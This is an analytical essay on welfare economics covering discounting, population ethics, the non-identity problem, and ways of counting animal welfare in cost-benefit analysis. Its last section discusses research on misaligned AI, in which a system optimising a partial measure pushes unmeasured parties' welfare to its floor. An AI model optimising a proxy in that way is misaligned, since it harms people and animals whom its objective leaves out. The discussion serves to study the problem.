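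Choosing a single rate also hides uncertainty about what the rate should be. An analyst who thinks 1 percent and 7 percent equally likely to be right should average the present values they produce, not the rates themselves. At those rates, $1 million in 100 years has a present value of $370,000 or $1,150. The average is about $185,000, the same as discounting at 1.7 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent would give only $20,000. For a loss in 10 years, averaging the present values is the same as discounting at 3.5 percent. The equivalent rate falls as losses get more distant because high rates make distant losses so small that low rates supply nearly all of the average. Cordes accepts that such declining rates have support, but warns that the schedule depends heavily on which rates the analyst considers possible.

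### How many people there will be

All these calculations treat the future population as fixed. But policies on childcare, housing, education and the climate can change how many people will exist, and an analyst then needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, each person has a welfare of 8 on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Free childcare would raise their welfare to 9, and would lead to 20 million more people being born, each with a welfare of 3 because the country would become crowded.

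On the total view, the better outcome has the larger sum of welfare, and on the average view, it has the higher welfare per person. A critical-level view counts each life by how far its welfare is above or below a fixed level, here 5, so a life at 3 lowers the total by 2. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so creating happy people does not count as an improvement.

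| View | Without free childcare | With free childcare | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 million | 150 million | With |
| Average | 8 | 5 | Without |
| Critical-level, set at 5 | 30 million | 0 | Without |
| Person-affecting | Existing people at 8 | The same people at 9 | With |

The total and person-affecting views agree here for different reasons. If crowding lowered the existing people's welfare to 7, the total with free childcare would still be higher, at 130 million, but the person-affecting verdict would reverse. The critical-level verdict depends on the level chosen. If it were 2 instead of 5, the scores would be 60 million and 90 million, and the larger population would score higher.

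In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explains the appeal of the person-affecting view by imagining a button that would create Eve, a woman who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so she has no complaint. The view can still forbid creating someone whose life would be miserable, because that person would exist and have a complaint.

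The other three views also have implications that most people find hard to accept. The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion. A population of 1,001 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, has a slightly larger total and therefore counts as better. The same conclusion follows however good the lives in the first population are, as long as the second is large enough.

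On the average view, adding miserable people can be an improvement. If everyone alive has a welfare of −10, adding an equal number of people at −8 raises the average to −9. A critical level of 5 avoids the original repugnant conclusion, but it makes adding ten people at 3 worse than adding one person at −10, because the ten lower the score by 20 and the one lowers it by 15. Parfit looked for a theory that avoids such results, which he called Theory X, but admitted in 1984 that he had not found it.

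### Population and the price of carbon

Scovronick and colleagues tested how much this matters for a real policy. They ran DICE with the United Nations' high, medium and low population forecasts, extended beyond 2100, and calculated the best path of carbon prices on the total and average views. The two objectives are

$$W_{\text{total}}=\sum_t\frac{N_t\,u(c_t)}{(1+\delta)^t}\qquad W_{\text{average}}=\sum_t\frac{u(c_t)}{(1+\delta)^t}$$

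where $N_t$ is the number of people in period $t$ and $u(c_t)$ is the welfare of a person with average consumption. The formulas differ only in $N_t$.

Assuming the high population forecast instead of the low one raised the best carbon price in 2025 by 85 percent on the total view and by 5 percent on the average view. By 2050, the gap on the total view was 120 percent. On that view, the world could also finish cutting its emissions more than half a century later with the low forecast. A larger population produces more emissions on either view, but the extra emissions take decades to build up. On the total view, the larger number of people who will suffer from the warming also justifies a higher price straight away, so the best peak temperature was lower with more people, even though they would emit more.

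On the total view, population growth works like a cut in the rate of time preference. If the population grows by 1.4 percent a year and time preference is 1.5 percent, average welfare in a later year has about the same weight as it would with no growth and a time preference of 0.1 percent. Scovronick and colleagues calculate that switching between the high and low population forecasts has the same effect as changing time preference by about 1.4 percentage points. The choice of forecast can therefore matter as much as the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates of time preference, but it has attracted much less debate.

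They also compared the populations themselves, each with its best climate policy. The figures are total discounted welfare on each view, as a percentage of its value under the medium forecast.

| View | High forecast | Medium forecast | Low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Average | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |

This creates a problem for people who recommend slower population growth as climate policy. On the total view, moving from the medium to the low population forecast would cut the near-term cost of limiting warming by tens of billions of dollars a year, more than enough to pay for some voluntary education and family planning programmes. But the same view ranks the smaller population as far worse, because it contains far fewer good lives. The average view ranks the smaller population slightly higher, but gives almost no near-term savings. Leading models of this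 kind all use the total view, so anyone who cites them in support of a smaller population has to find large benefits that the models leave out.

The exact percentages in the total row call for some caution because they depend on the model's zero point for welfare. Raising it would reduce the value of every extra life, as a critical level does, and shrink the gap between the forecasts.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, suggest that the practical problem may be smaller than the philosophical one, because different views could still recommend the same climate policy. The DICE results partly support this, since a larger future population raises the recommended carbon price and lowers the recommended peak temperature on both views. An official can therefore decide whether to raise a carbon tax without settling population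 ethics, but may need to settle it to decide by how much.

### Who they will be

A policy can also change which people are born. If a new bus timetable gets a man home an hour later, he and his wife may conceive at a different moment, from a different sperm, and so have a different child. That child will grow up to affect other people's timing. Within a few decades of a sizeable policy, the population may include none of the people who would otherwise have been born. Parfit called the moral difficulty this creates the non-identity problem.

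Crespi (2008), in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of a government that saves billions of dollars by packing its radioactive waste into steel barrels and dropping them in the Pacific. The barrels leak centuries later. By then, everyone alive exists only because of the policy, since different people would have been born if the money had been spent differently. If their lives are worth living, the dumping has made none of them worse off. On a simple person-affecting view, it is hard to say why the dumping was wrong.

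According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, by the 1980s many philosophers thought the obvious solution was to give up the person-affecting idea that a choice must be worse for somebody to be wrong. Parfit held that it makes no moral difference whether the people who suffer from a bad policy would have existed without it. Others have tried to keep the person-affecting idea. *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* discusses Thomas Bontly's argument that a risky policy harms its later victims by causing the catastrophe that hits them. Bontly also has to show that the policy does not benefit them even more by leading to their existence. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, argues for accepting that such choices are not wrong.

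Parfit worried about what officials might do with the non-identity problem. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes him admitting that he was tempted to suppress the argument, because he did not want people to care less about the remote effects of policy. In his last paper, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he tried a different answer, arguing that being created with a good life can benefit a person even though not being created would have been no worse for them. On this view, a policy that leads to worse lives gives people smaller benefits than another policy would have given to different people.

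Crespi thinks the problem may be fatal to cost-benefit analysis. Analysts value the leak by asking what its victims would pay to live without it, but those people could never have lived without it. If analysts instead ask what the victims would pay to exist at all, the answer is an enormous sum. The same is true of the people who would exist under any other policy, so every policy has enormous benefits of unknown size and analysts cannot rank the policies. Discounting does not help much. Even at 15 percent a year, it shrinks benefits 30 years away only by a factor of about 66, which Crespi thinks is far too little to stop them from outweighing the interests of people alive now.

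The legal scholar Eric Posner replied to Crespi in a letter that the two groups' interests in existing should cancel out, since it makes no moral difference which group comes into being. An example without discounting supports him. Suppose a million people will live near the coast when the barrels leak. Each would pay $1 million for a life without the leak and $900,000 for a life with it, and dumping saves $50 billion today.

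Safe storage leads to lives worth $1,000 billion. Dumping leads to lives worth $900 billion and saves $50 billion, so storage is better by $50 billion. An analyst who wrongly assumes the same people would live either way reaches the same $50 billion difference by subtracting the $50 billion of savings from $100 billion of harm. If each life were worth half a million dollars more, both totals would rise by $500 billion and the difference would stay the same. The benefits of existing cannot affect the ranking when they are equally large under both options, though Crespi objects that they are too large to leave out and are all in the same direction.

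Posner's reply depends on the two groups being the same size. If dumping led to 1.1 million people instead of a million, their lives would be worth $990 billion. Once the savings are added, dumping would win by $40 billion on the total view, although each person would be worse off than the people under safe storage. The analyst would again have to choose between the total and average views. Crespi is also right that the usual interpretation of cost-benefit analysis fails here. Economists often say that a policy passes when the winners could compensate the losers, but someone who would never have existed without the policy is not a loser whom anyone could compensate. An analyst can still compare the welfare of whoever exists under each option, as a social welfare function does.

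### Measuring what they inherit

Another way to include future people is to measure what they will inherit. Economists divide this inheritance into produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as skills and health, and natural capital such as soil, forests and a stable climate. They put a price on each and check whether the total is rising or falling. This lets statisticians use things they can observe today, without having to identify the people who will inherit them.

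Measuring a country's capital, including its natural resources, can catch losses that GDP misses. Suppose a country fells a forest worth $100 million, spends $60 million of the proceeds on building schools worth that amount, and spends the remaining $40 million on fuel subsidies. Its GDP rises while it cuts the timber, but its capital falls by $40 million. Kysar argues that governments would need accounts of this kind before they could claim that economic growth compensates future people for environmental damage. He worries that without them, officials may mistake consumption for investment and fail to count important natural resources at all.

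Setting the prices requires some of the choices that the method seemed to avoid. A wetland that gives a city flood protection worth $1 million a year forever is worth $50 million at a 2 percent discount rate and about $14 million at 7 percent. If a developer replaces it with a factory worth $20 million, the country's capital falls when calculated with the 2 percent rate but rises with the 7 percent rate. Whether the country is leaving enough can also depend on whether the analyst uses total capital or capital per person. If total capital grows from 500 to 550 while the population grows from 10 to 12, capital per person falls from 50 to about 46.

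Adding everything up in one total also assumes that one kind of capital can replace another. A country can make up for fewer tractors with more lorries, but a bigger fishing fleet is no use once the fish are gone. A statistician could set separate minimums for fish, groundwater and the climate, though someone would then have to decide what future people cannot do without. Even when the total rises for good reasons, it doesn't show who will own the capital, and a few families could inherit nearly all of it.

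The generations in between may also spend what was meant for later ones. The legal scholars Dexter Samida and David Weisbach suggest that this risk may be the same however a generation passes on its wealth. Kysar disagrees and cites Chicago, whose planners set aside miles of valuable lakeshore as public ground to be kept free of buildings forever. He thinks this made later generations see the land as something they had no right to sell. A capital account would value the lakeshore the same as shares of equal price, although a mayor could sell the shares much more easily.

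## Counting animals

A hen is alive now, unlike a person who will be born in 2126, so an inspector can look at her. But she cannot describe how she feels or pay for anything, and economists have no agreed way of comparing her welfare with a person's. The problem of population size also arises here, because farmers decide how many hens there will be.

*Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews 73 publications on how to include animals directly in these methods and arranges the choices as a checklist. An analyst chooses a concept of welfare, estimates each species' capacity for it, picks indicators, sets weights, adds up the results and, if a regulator wants a monetary figure, converts the total into money. Governments rarely complete these steps. When a policy's main purpose is to help animals, officials in the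 European Union, Britain and the United States sometimes describe or quantify its effect on them, but they have not put a price on that effect from the animals' point of view.

Where animal welfare has a price, the price comes from people. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) proposes a method for British policy appraisal in which assessors score farm animals' welfare from 0 to 100 and value each improvement by what food shoppers say they would pay for it. The animals therefore count only indirectly, through the people who buy food.

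### How an animal is doing

Adler's three concepts of welfare apply to animals too, but each needs an extra assumption. The hedonist view counts only pleasure and suffering, and most studies that calculate a final number use it. Critics object that feelings may matter more to humans than to other species, in which case measuring only feelings would build in a bias towards humans.

A preference view counts whether animals get what they want. Researchers can estimate how much a pig values food by making it work harder for each portion and recording how much less it eats. The view assumes that animals want what is good for them, though dogs will eat chocolate, which poisons them. Economists have written down preference measures, but Dusel and Wieck found none that used results from such experiments.

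An objective list counts goods such as health or company whether or not the animal wants them. A pig can be as healthy as a person but cannot play the piano, so the choice of goods can determine in advance whether pigs and people are capable of equal welfare.

Farm inspectors can record what animals have (space per bird), what farmers do to them (docking tails) or how the animals are faring (how many limp). A barn can meet every rule on space and still be full of lame chickens. Yet one of the worked examples uses only space, days at pasture and hours in transport. The economists Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich relied on experts' ratings of how badly each type of farm violates the Five Freedoms, a standard list that includes freedom from hunger, pain and fear. None of the examples uses injuries or lameness directly, although animal scientists have many ways of measuring them.

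The scale also needs a zero point to separate good lives from bad ones. Dusel and Wieck describe one study that allows only zero or positive welfare, on the assumption that death is not in an animal's interest. Another allows only negative welfare, partly to avoid the conclusion that farmers should raise more animals. Both restrictions fix whether a farmed animal's life counts as good or bad before any evidence from farms is considered.

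### How much a chicken can feel

An animal's capacity for welfare is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in. An analyst needs it because animal scientists usually judge a hen's welfare relative to other hens, which doesn't show how her suffering compares with a person's.

Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, gives an example from a research group that compares ways of doing good. Suppose a chicken's capacity is 10 percent of a human's. In a cage she is halfway to the worst state she can be in, and in a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way. If the good and bad halves of the scale are the same size for both species, the move is worth

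$$0.25\times 0.10=0.025$$

years of healthy human life per hen per year. Moving 40 hens for a year would then do as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year. If the capacity were 33 percent, 12 hens would be enough.

No instrument measures how intense an animal's pain is, so Fischer's team worked from indirect signs. They started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal to learn or to choose between options. They used these theories to list about 100 traits that might go with more intense feeling, then searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species. They built several models from the findings and ran simulations to get a range of results. They also adjusted for the probability that a species feels anything at all and, partially, for how quickly it seems to experience time.

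The project's later version is a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which Fischer says took another year and a half of work (*New Open Access Book*). The table shows both sets of estimates, with human capacity set to 1.

| Species | 2023, 5th percentile | 2023, median | 2023, 95th percentile | Book, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
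| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

The book's figures for pigs and chickens are close to the old ones, but its figure for shrimp is almost nine times as high. Part of that rise comes from comparing the book's mean with an older median, since a small chance of a very high capacity pulls up the mean. The spread matters more than either number, because the 2023 range for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, a more than 400-fold difference.

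The figure of 0.332 for a chicken compares the intensity of its experiences with a person's at a single moment, assuming that only experiences matter. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, who also lives much longer. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders. Its researchers trust a rougher claim more, and give a 65 percent chance that humans and the farmed vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of one another, if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient. They think that someone who rejects hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds, but not by much more.

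Other researchers get far lower numbers by counting neurons. Budolfson and Spears got 0.017, 0.0017 or 0.000003 for a chicken, depending on how they assumed capacity grows with the number of neurons. Espinosa and Treich counted only neurons in the cortex and got 0.0035. The lowest of these is about a hundred-thousandth of Fischer's median. Even people who use neuron counts do so mainly to show that the calculation is possible, and many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling.

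In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) also criticises the trait list. A shrimp may score low because nobody has studied it. The list treats each trait as either present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo can both count as social. A list of 5,000 traits might give quite different results from the 48 that one of the models uses. Brobin also describes a model that the 2023 estimates left out, which gives every species the same capacity. Including it would raise the figures for shrimp and flies most, and may explain some of the change in the book.

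Fischer replied that he agreed with all of this and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He called the models toys that nobody should trust on their own. In his view, the project rests on a general argument that if only feelings matter, species probably differ little, so anyone who claims a large difference has to justify it. Someone who thinks a chicken obviously feels much less than a person will want the other side to provide the proof. Fischer also thinks that people should have low confidence in the alternatives, including neuron counts.

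Another objection is that any such list takes humans as the model. A solitary animal does not suffer from the lack of romantic love, and a dog could regard a human's poor sense of smell as a sad limitation. Dusel and Wieck think the arguments for equal capacity are as strong as those for unequal capacity. If they are right, even the book's figure for chickens is less than half what it should be.

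### The same discount twice

Capacity concerns how much welfare an animal can have. Philosophers use the term "moral status" for a separate question, whether a given amount of welfare matters less when it belongs to a pig than when it belongs to a person. Rethink Priorities set out the two main answers in preparatory work from 2020. Peter Singer holds that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, while Shelly Kagan holds that status comes in degrees. Kagan imagines a mouse and a person drowning, with the same at stake for each, and finds it very hard to believe that a rescuer should toss a coin to choose between them.

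An analyst who confuses the two questions can discount animals twice. Suppose a vet scores a pig's pain at 40 on a scale where 100 is the worst pain a human can feel, and pigs have half the human capacity for pain. The score already reflects the lower capacity, so multiplying it by 0.5 to get 20 would be a mistake. If 100 had meant the worst pain a pig can feel, 20 would have been correct. Dusel and Wieck warn that the worked examples measure how an animal is doing separately from what it is capable of, which makes it hard to tell how many discounts a final figure contains.

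Analysts cannot take a weight for animal suffering directly from surveys. In a Swedish survey of 1,072 people, 49 percent said animal suffering should count as much as human suffering, and 44 percent said it should count for less. In an American survey, the average answers implied that one person's suffering equals that of 8,000 to 14,000 farm animals. The questions differed, and nobody knows whether respondents were judging how much animals feel or how much those feelings matter.

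The rule for adding up welfare can also change the result a great deal. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to the worse off, so it would favour farmed animals, which are plausibly among the worst off of all. Two philosophers in the review conclude that it would require veganism and a large shift of resources from people to animals.

People's sympathy for animals is also difficult to count. Suppose a ban on cages makes a million hens better off and a thousand neighbours happier. Counting the neighbours' sympathy as well as the hens' welfare may count the hens twice, but leaving it out ignores a real part of human welfare. Economists in the review disagree about which to do. Most governments count only the benefit to people, which leaves out the hens' own welfare.

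### What a hen would pay

Economists have tried three ways of putting a monetary value on animal welfare. One takes the value of a healthy year for a human and reduces it for animals. Another compares an animal's life with a very poor person's. The third asks how much feed an animal would give up and multiplies that by the market price of feed. Nobody has yet produced a final figure with the feed method. Dusel and Wieck convert the results of the other two into the following costs to the birds per kilogram of conventional chicken meat.

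| Study | Cost to the chickens, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Espinosa and Treich | €17 or €62 |
| Rusman and colleagues | €22 |
| Kuruc and McFadden | €4,107 |

With a range this wide, a ministry could support almost any policy by choosing its study.

A simpler approach would treat animals like everyone else in cost-benefit analysis. Leitzel and Shaikh work out the consequences in *The economic standing of animals*. The analysis would still value gains by what the gainers would pay for them and losses by what the losers would accept as compensation, but animals have no money. Giving them standing would therefore add an enormous number of extremely poor participants, including the 9 billion chickens that American farmers send to slaughter for meat each year.

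Suppose a rule would give 10,000 hens more space at a cost of $1 per hen. The hens would benefit but have no money to offer, so the rule fails by $10,000. The opposite rule would take the same space away and save the farmer $1 per hen, but it might take $3 worth of better feed and bedding to make each hen as well off as before, so this rule fails by $20,000. Since neither change passes, the hens are left with whatever space they already have.

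Standing of this kind would block reforms that harm animals, but it would not secure improvements that cost people more than a little. Its effect would therefore depend heavily on when a government granted it. Before factory farming spread, it might have prevented crowded barns, but today it would mostly keep them from getting worse. Leitzel and Shaikh regard this as the least that standing would achieve, because many analysts give more weight to a dollar that goes to someone poor, and animals are poorer than any human. They also suggest that, as an easy first step, analysts could state roughly how many animals a policy affects and how much those effects would have to be worth to change the analysis's conclusion.

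Even the value of a dollar to an animal is open to dispute. An extra $100 might do far more for a pig than for a middle-class person. But studies that multiply a pig's welfare by a small neuron-based weight and then convert it into money also lower the estimated value of a dollar to the pig. The studies do not say whether this is intended.

### Pricing a substitute

Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, thinks most of this work has the wrong starting point. Economists developed what he calls positive welfare economics to judge policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. They ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Converting a bird's welfare into human units and pricing it like the human equivalent reintroduces such comparisons.

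He proposes to value a harm at the cost of making up for it, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the animal experiences. If a wind farm will kill bats, the analyst lists measures that would save other bats, such as painting turbine blades black, putting up bat boxes or switching turbines off at certain times, and ranks them by cost per bat saved. The analyst then prices the deaths at the cost of the most expensive measure needed to make up for them. Protecting habitat costs about $13,000 per bat by one estimate, so a wind farm that will kill 20 bats has an extra cost of about $260,000.

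This method gives usable numbers for a wind farm, but the price it puts on an animal reflects how well humans already protect the species. Tigers are priced at more than $200,000 each because they already get so much protection. Prices are low for animals that people have neglected because easy ways of helping them remain. Davidson accepts this and points out that saving a human life also costs less in poor countries. The method also still involves comparing individuals. A bat box doesn't help the bat that the turbine kills, so unless the same bats face the danger and get the boxes, the analyst is assuming that one bat's life makes up for another's.

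Davidson says the method mostly does not cover farm animals, because it works for small changes in risk and their confinement is severe and certain. He doubts that any amount of better feed could compensate a chicken for sharing a square metre with 18 others instead of roaming outdoors. An analyst could estimate what would compensate a free-range hen for a one-in-a-thousand chance of such confinement, then multiply by a thousand, but Davidson does not do this calculation. In such cases, he thinks policymakers must either compare welfare directly or rule the practice out as a violation of rights.

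Those who compare species can reply that economists already compare people's welfare whenever they use a social welfare function or give extra weight to the poor. Davidson makes such a comparison himself when he says that a policy that gains a billionaire €1,000 and costs a poor person €900 passes the usual test but very probably lowers overall welfare. He has shown that one school of economics cannot accommodate these comparisons, which is a problem for analysts who claim to belong to it. Analysts who openly use a social welfare function don't claim to belong to that school, but they still need numbers as uncertain as Fischer's.

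### The price of an American diet

Kuruc and McFadden (2023), in *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, took the open route and calculated what eating meat costs animals and future people together. They added farmed animals to a version of Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, and judged outcomes by

$$W=\sum_t\frac{1}{(1+\delta)^t}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{P_t}\left(u_{i,t}-\bar u\right)+w\sum_{j=1}^{A_t}\left(u^A_{j,t}-\bar u\right)\right]$$

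In year $t$ there are $P_t$ people with welfare $u$ and $A_t$ animals with welfare $u^A$. The neutral level $\bar u$ is the welfare of a life in which good and bad experiences balance. The welfare weight on animals is $w$, and $\delta$ is the rate of time preference. The function is a form of the total view because it subtracts only the neutral level from each life's welfare.

Kuruc and McFadden set $w$ at 1, so equally intense experiences count equally. If a person and a cow are in equal pain and there is only one painkiller, anyone who would give it to the person just because they are a person must want a $w$ below 1. Any difference in how much cows and people feel belongs in $u^A$, so a weight of 1 does not imply that cows feel as much as people do.

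Raising one more animal that lives for $L$ years changes the total by

$$\Delta W=-(\text{climate harm to people})+w\,L\,(u^A-\bar u)$$

The climate term is always a loss. As long as animals count at all, the other term is a loss if the animal's life is worse than neutral and a gain if it is better, whatever the values of $w$ and $L$. A larger weight increases the size of that loss or gain, so someone who comes to care more about chickens could end up recommending fewer of them or many more.

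For their main result, Kuruc and McFadden set the neutral level of welfare at that of a person living on $1.90 a day, then the international poverty line. They set a farmed animal's welfare at that of a person living on $1.00 a day, a choice they call arbitrary. They accept that their neutral level may seem demeaning because it implies that millions of people have lives not worth living. They also accept that many of those people surely enjoy their lives.

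With these assumptions, the meat in an average American's diet costs $122,837 a year. Climate harm accounts for $47 of this and the animals' welfare for the rest.

The formula turns bad lives into such large sums in two steps. With Nordhaus's value of 1.45 for $\theta$, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, a year on $1.00 a day has 0.8 to 0.9 fewer units of welfare than a year on $1.90 a day. Kuruc and McFadden then ask how much extra income, spread across the whole world, would make up the loss. If the average person consumes $12,000 a year, an extra $1,000 adds only about 0.027 units. Making up for one animal's year therefore takes roughly $30,000, and the average diet uses about four animal years annually.

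Much of the headline figure depends on who receives the compensation. By assumption, a person on $1.00 a day is as far below neutral as the animal. Giving that person the missing 90 cents a day would cost about $330 a year and add as much welfare as the $30,000 spread across everybody. Measured this way, the same diet costs about $1,300 a year. The welfare loss is the same, so the $122,837 is best read as a sign of how little extra money does for people who are already comfortable.

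The result is robust as long as the animals' lives are bad. If a farmed animal's life were equivalent to $1.80 a day, only just below neutral, the formula would still put the diet's cost at about $9,000. Kuruc and McFadden also calculated that, once people's enjoyment of meat counts, the world should shrink animal farming by 45 percent in the main case and by 10 percent at $1.80 a day. They built in a strong preference for keeping some meat, since the value of another portion in their model rises without limit as meat disappears.

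### Beef or chicken

People who change their diet to help the climate often replace beef with chicken. The model shows why they do this and why it may be a mistake. The table gives costs for a serving with 20 grams of protein, about the amount in one hamburger.

| | Animal life used | Climate cost | Cost to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 0.0017 years | $0.17 | $56.14 |
| Pork | 0.0010 years | $0.03 | $32.76 |
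| Chicken | 0.0103 years | $0.01 | $325.34 |

Beef does 17 times as much climate harm as chicken. But because chickens are small, a serving of chicken uses up almost four days of an animal's life, compared with about 15 hours for a serving of beef. If the measure also counts animal welfare, chicken does nearly six times as much harm as beef. A shopper who followed the climate figures exactly would therefore do more harm each time they replaced beef with chicken.

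Kuruc and McFadden tested how wrong their estimates would have to be for the climate ranking to return. If animal costs were 1 percent of the baseline, climate damage would also have to be about 35 times as high, with a social cost of carbon near $1,000 a tonne. If animal costs were 5 percent of the baseline, the social cost of carbon would have to be near $7,000. They report that common arguments for a higher social cost of carbon usually lead to values between $100 and $500. Scaling up the climate column alone would restore the ranking at about 17 times the damage instead of 35. Their figure is probably higher because they raise the damage partly by giving more weight to the distant future, which adds more to the cost of long-lasting carbon dioxide than to that of the short-lived methane that cattle produce.

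If climate damage stays at the baseline, the ranking reverses only when the weight on both species falls below about 0.0006. Budolfson and Spears's lowest neuron-based figure for a chicken is far below this threshold, while Fischer's median is hundreds of times above it.

The weak point is the assumption that a year of life is equally bad for every farmed animal. Beef would do more harm than chicken if a cow's year were about 5.8 times as bad as a chicken's. Someone who scales suffering by neurons could easily reach that ratio, because cattle have many more neurons than chickens. Rethink Priorities gives no figure for cattle, but it thinks the capacities of the farmed vertebrates it studied probably differ by no more than a factor of two, which would leave chicken clearly more harmful. Kuruc and McFadden add that most researchers think beef cattle live better than factory-farmed chickens.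 The reversal is therefore fairly convincing for anyone who thinks these animals' lives are bad and their capacities are similar, but it doesn't show that beef is harmless, and beans would avoid the harms of both.

### If the lives are worth living

Nobody can test whether a chicken's life is worse than no life at all, but Kuruc and McFadden give four reasons to think so. People put down sick pets out of kindness, and the typical farmed animal is probably worse off than many of those pets. They also expect that a year as a human on $1.90 a day would have more happiness and less stress, boredom and pain than a year as a factory-farmed animal. If factory-farmed animals had good lives, enough factory farms would make up for the disappearance of humanity, a conclusion they find absurd. Finally, in a French survey by Espinosa and Treich, large majorities of students, philosophers, activists and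 even farmers judged that chickens in intensive indoor systems do not have lives worth living.

The argument about humanity's disappearance is the least convincing of these. It has the same form as the repugnant conclusion, with chickens instead of people, and it counts against adding up welfare across lives just as much as against the claim that the lives are good. The survey only shows what people believe, but it carries some weight because farmers agreed, and they know the animals and have an interest in saying otherwise.

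Tännsjö (2016) and Thompson (2020) disagree. They point out that farms provide food and protection from predators, which they think can make a life worth living. Leitzel and Shaikh acknowledge these advantages but weigh them against extreme crowding, beak trimming without anaesthetic, and crates in which a sow cannot turn around.

If the animals' lives are good, the model implies the opposite. The huge costs become benefits that are nearly as large, and the world should raise many more animals even though this would warm the planet. Philosophers call the idea that eating more pigs lets more pigs live the logic of the larder. Kuruc and McFadden put little trust in their model here. They argue that the total view is unusually favorable to adding lives, so their figures are a lower bound on the harm. That is true compared with the average view or a rule that gives priority to the worst off,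 but not compared with a person-affecting view, on which preventing a miserable life benefits nobody.

A critical-level view offers a way to avoid the conclusion that farming animals does good whenever their lives are worth living, because it requires a life to be better than that before it adds anything to the total. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson studied such a rule for animals in 1992. Applied to whole lifetimes, the rule also counts against early slaughter. Suppose a pig gains 2 units of welfare a month and the critical level is 10. If the farmer kills the pig at four months, it has had 8 units and lowers the total by 2. If it lives for two years, it has had 48 units and raises the total by 38. But the rule also implies that it would have been better if the pig killed at four months had never lived, although it enjoyed its life.

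Dusel and Wieck worry about a more practical consequence of adding up welfare. If 1,000 hens each have a welfare of −2, the total is −2,000. A government can raise it to −1,000 by halving the number of hens or by making each hen's life half as bad. The two policies score the same, and officials may find it easier to reduce the number of hens than to improve their lives. If farmers improved conditions until each hen's welfare was +1, adding hens would raise the total, so a government following the measure would then increase their number.

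## What optimisation does to those left out

Most measures leave out hens, and many leave out foreigners or people not yet born. How much these parties lose depends partly on how hard someone optimises the measure. An official who chooses between two bridge designs can do no more harm than the worse bridge would. Someone who searches thousands of plans for the highest score is much more likely to find one that achieves it by harming an omitted party. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out where such a search ends. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts their end point but disagrees about when it is bad.

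### Why the omitted end at the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who cares about many things but can specify only some of them to an AI system. They describe the world as a list of numbers, called features, each with a minimum value. True value depends on all the features, but the system maximises a measure that depends on only some. A cost function limits which combinations of features are possible, so nobody can have everything at once.

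In the original model, the features are things that one designer wants, such as advertising revenue and the well-being of a website's users. Neth also lets a feature stand for the well-being of one person. On that reading, the model describes any welfare measure that counts some parties and omits others. This reading assumes that there is a right way to weigh one party's gain against another's, a problem Neth sets aside. It also assumes that true value includes everyone, so it does not apply to a planning ministry that cares only about residents.

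Write $s_i$ for the welfare of party $i$ and $b_i$ for its floor. The optimiser, which may be an official, a company or a program, solves

$$\max_s\ \hat u(s_{\text{counted}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)\le 0,\quad s_i\ge b_i$$

The measure $\hat u$ rises whenever a counted party gains, and the cost $c$ rises whenever any party gains, counted or not. Both change smoothly enough that a small reduction in $c$ always allows a small increase in $\hat u$. Under these assumptions, if the optimiser settles on a state with the highest possible score, every omitted party is at its floor in that state.

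Imagine a farm where the measure counts shoppers and omits hens. As long as the hens are even slightly above their floor, the farmer can take away a little of their straw and use the money saved to make eggs cheaper. Taking the straw doesn't lower the score, because the hens aren't counted, and cheaper eggs raise it, because the shoppers gain. The score can therefore be as high as possible only when the hens are at their floor.

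This argument holds even if the farmer does not dislike hens and the shoppers gain little. A saving of a tenth of a cent per hen is enough. Adding more omitted parties does not protect any of them, since the same step works on each. But the theorem establishes only the end point, not the route or how long it takes. It also does not show that the end point is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal".

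### Two people and twenty units

Neth gives an example with two features. Let $x$ be the welfare of a resident whom the measure counts and $y$ the welfare of a foreigner whom it omits. Both have a floor of 0, true value is $x+y$, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

Each unit of welfare takes twice as much to produce as the one before. The highest possible total welfare is about 6.64, with both people at 3.32. The table shows the highest welfare the resident can reach as the foreigner's falls.

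| Foreigner | Resident, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
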